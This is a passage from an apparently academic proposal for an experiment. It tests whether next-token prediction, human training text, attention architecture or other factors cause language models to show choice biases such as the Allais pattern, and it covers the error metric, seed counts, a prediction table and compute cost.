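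Filtering human choices out of ordinary text would take less work than it sounds but would be much less reliable. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that scientific papers about a bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. A filter would therefore have to remove textbooks that call the Allais pattern a mistake, as well as text that records people making it.

For the architecture, the experimenter could compare a causal mask with attention in both directions over the tokens the model has been given. Both work with either objective, but next-token prediction with attention in both directions requires running the network again for every token, so that its input never includes the token it has to predict. A state-space model would also be worth adding, since the other two options are both transformers.

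The test would use base models, new amounts and probabilities, and Allais pairs, which the experimenter would leave out of both training texts. Let a be the probability the model gives to A in the first choice and c the probability it gives to C in the second. If the questions are separate, the rate of A with D minus the rate of B with C is

signed error = a(1 − c) − (1 − a)c = a − c

The experimenter can read a and c directly from the model's output, without sampling answers. The simulated maximiser provides the noise baseline. The options differ in expected utility by the same amount in both questions, so the maximiser makes mistakes equally often on each and its signed error is zero.

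A model that guesses would also score zero, so each model must pass a check in which one gamble is clearly better than the other. The experimenter should also swap the order of the options in half the questions.

Each version also needs to be trained with several random seeds. Five seeds per version would give 40 models, and the effect of each factor would be the difference in mean signed error between two groups of 20. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.1, the standard error of that difference is about 0.03, small enough to detect an effect of 0.1. If the standard deviation is about 0.44, as it was for OLMo's status quo bias, the standard error rises to 0.14, and five seeds are far too few to detect an effect of that size.

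### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each of the six explanations would predict if it were the only cause of the errors. "Error" means a signed error clearly different from zero. The prediction for architecture assumes that the causal mask causes the errors.

| Objective, source of choices, attention | Objective | Human text | Architecture | Limited computation | Post-training | Noise |
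|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, people, causal | Error | Error | Error | Error | None | None |
| Next-token, people, both directions | Error | Error | None | Error | None | None |
| Next-token, maximiser, causal | Error | None | Error | Error | None | None |
| Next-token, maximiser, both directions | Error | None | None | Error | None | None |
| Any-order, people, causal | None | Error | Error | Error | None | None |
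| Any-order, people, both directions | None | Error | None | Error | None | None |
| Any-order, maximiser, causal | None | None | Error | Error | None | None |
| Any-order, maximiser, both directions | None | None | None | Error | None | None |

The rows with human choices are less informative, because anyone who accepts that people make an error would expect to find it there. They show whether the experiment can detect an error at all, and how large a human-sized one is. The rows with the maximiser's choices are the main test, because a model could not have copied the error from those choices.

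Next-token models trained on the maximiser's choices can test the claim that next-token prediction causes the errors in any capable model. The claim would be refuted if these models, with both kinds of attention, passed the check with plainly better gambles and had a signed error near zero on the Allais pairs. "Near zero" means that the margin of error excludes values close to the error in the models trained on human choices. Refuting the claim for time consistency and framing would require the same result for those rules.

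The claim would gain support only if next-token models trained on the maximiser's choices made the error in the same direction with both kinds of attention, and the any-order models didn't make it. The gap should also persist with longer training, since a gap that closes would only show that models learn faster under one objective.

An error in all four versions trained on the maximiser's choices would be harder to interpret. It would fit limited computation, but also the broader claim that any training on predicting text leads to incoherent choices. Doubling the number of layers would help distinguish the two, because an error due to limited computation should then shrink. The post-training and noise explanations predict the same results throughout the table. The experimenter can separate them by tuning the eight versions afterwards and checking whether a signed error appears.

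A defender could fairly object that one perfectly consistent chooser is nothing like the internet. A third text, with choices by many maximisers with different tastes, would answer this objection. A model trained on it might well make errors, for the reasons given in the discussion of voting cycles. But both objectives have the same ideal solution on that text too, so the errors should appear under either one, and the mixture of writers would be as much a cause of them as the prediction of text.

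### Cost and size

Such an experiment would need little computing power and no new data on human choices. Zhu and colleagues trained each of their arithmetic models on a single consumer graphics card. The next-token versions with attention in both directions would need the most computation, because the network has to be rerun for every token. For a line of 26 tokens, that means processing 351 tokens instead of 26, about 13 times as many, which is still manageable at this size.

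It is unclear whether results from a model with 10 million weights apply to GPT-5.1. Size clearly matters among small models. When Zhu and colleagues shrank their model to 30,000 weights, the variation it explained in human choices fell from 58% to 31%, whereas cutting the training data from a million equations to 10,000 made no difference. Size can also change the form an error takes. In Salvatore and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-2 networks recalled the middle of the list worst, but the larger Llama network recalled nearly everything and showed the effect mainly in where it started recalling. The experimenter should therefore train models of at least three sizes and report whether the signed error grows or shrinks with size.

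Small models also can't handle every test. Allais pairs, delayed rewards and circular preferences can be written in a few symbols, but testing framing effects with a story about a disease outbreak requires a model that understands ordinary language. A small model could at most learn two notations for the same gamble, one showing what remains and one showing what is lost.

A negative result in small models would generalize to larger models better than a positive one. If small next-token models learn consistent choices from consistent text, the objective doesn't force the error, and anyone who still blames the objective would have to explain why the error should appear only in larger networks. If the small models do make the error, they may be too small to have learned the task.

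Continued training would let researchers test larger models without paying to build them. He and colleagues taught LLaDA new facts by extending its pretraining with about 1,500 statements. Researchers could extend the pretraining of LLaDA and Llama 3 8B in the same way, using each of the two sets of choices. Both models have already been trained on a great deal of human text, so if an error survived training on the maximiser's choices, its cause would be unclear. If the error disappeared from both models, next-token prediction would not be enough to sustain it in a model of that size.
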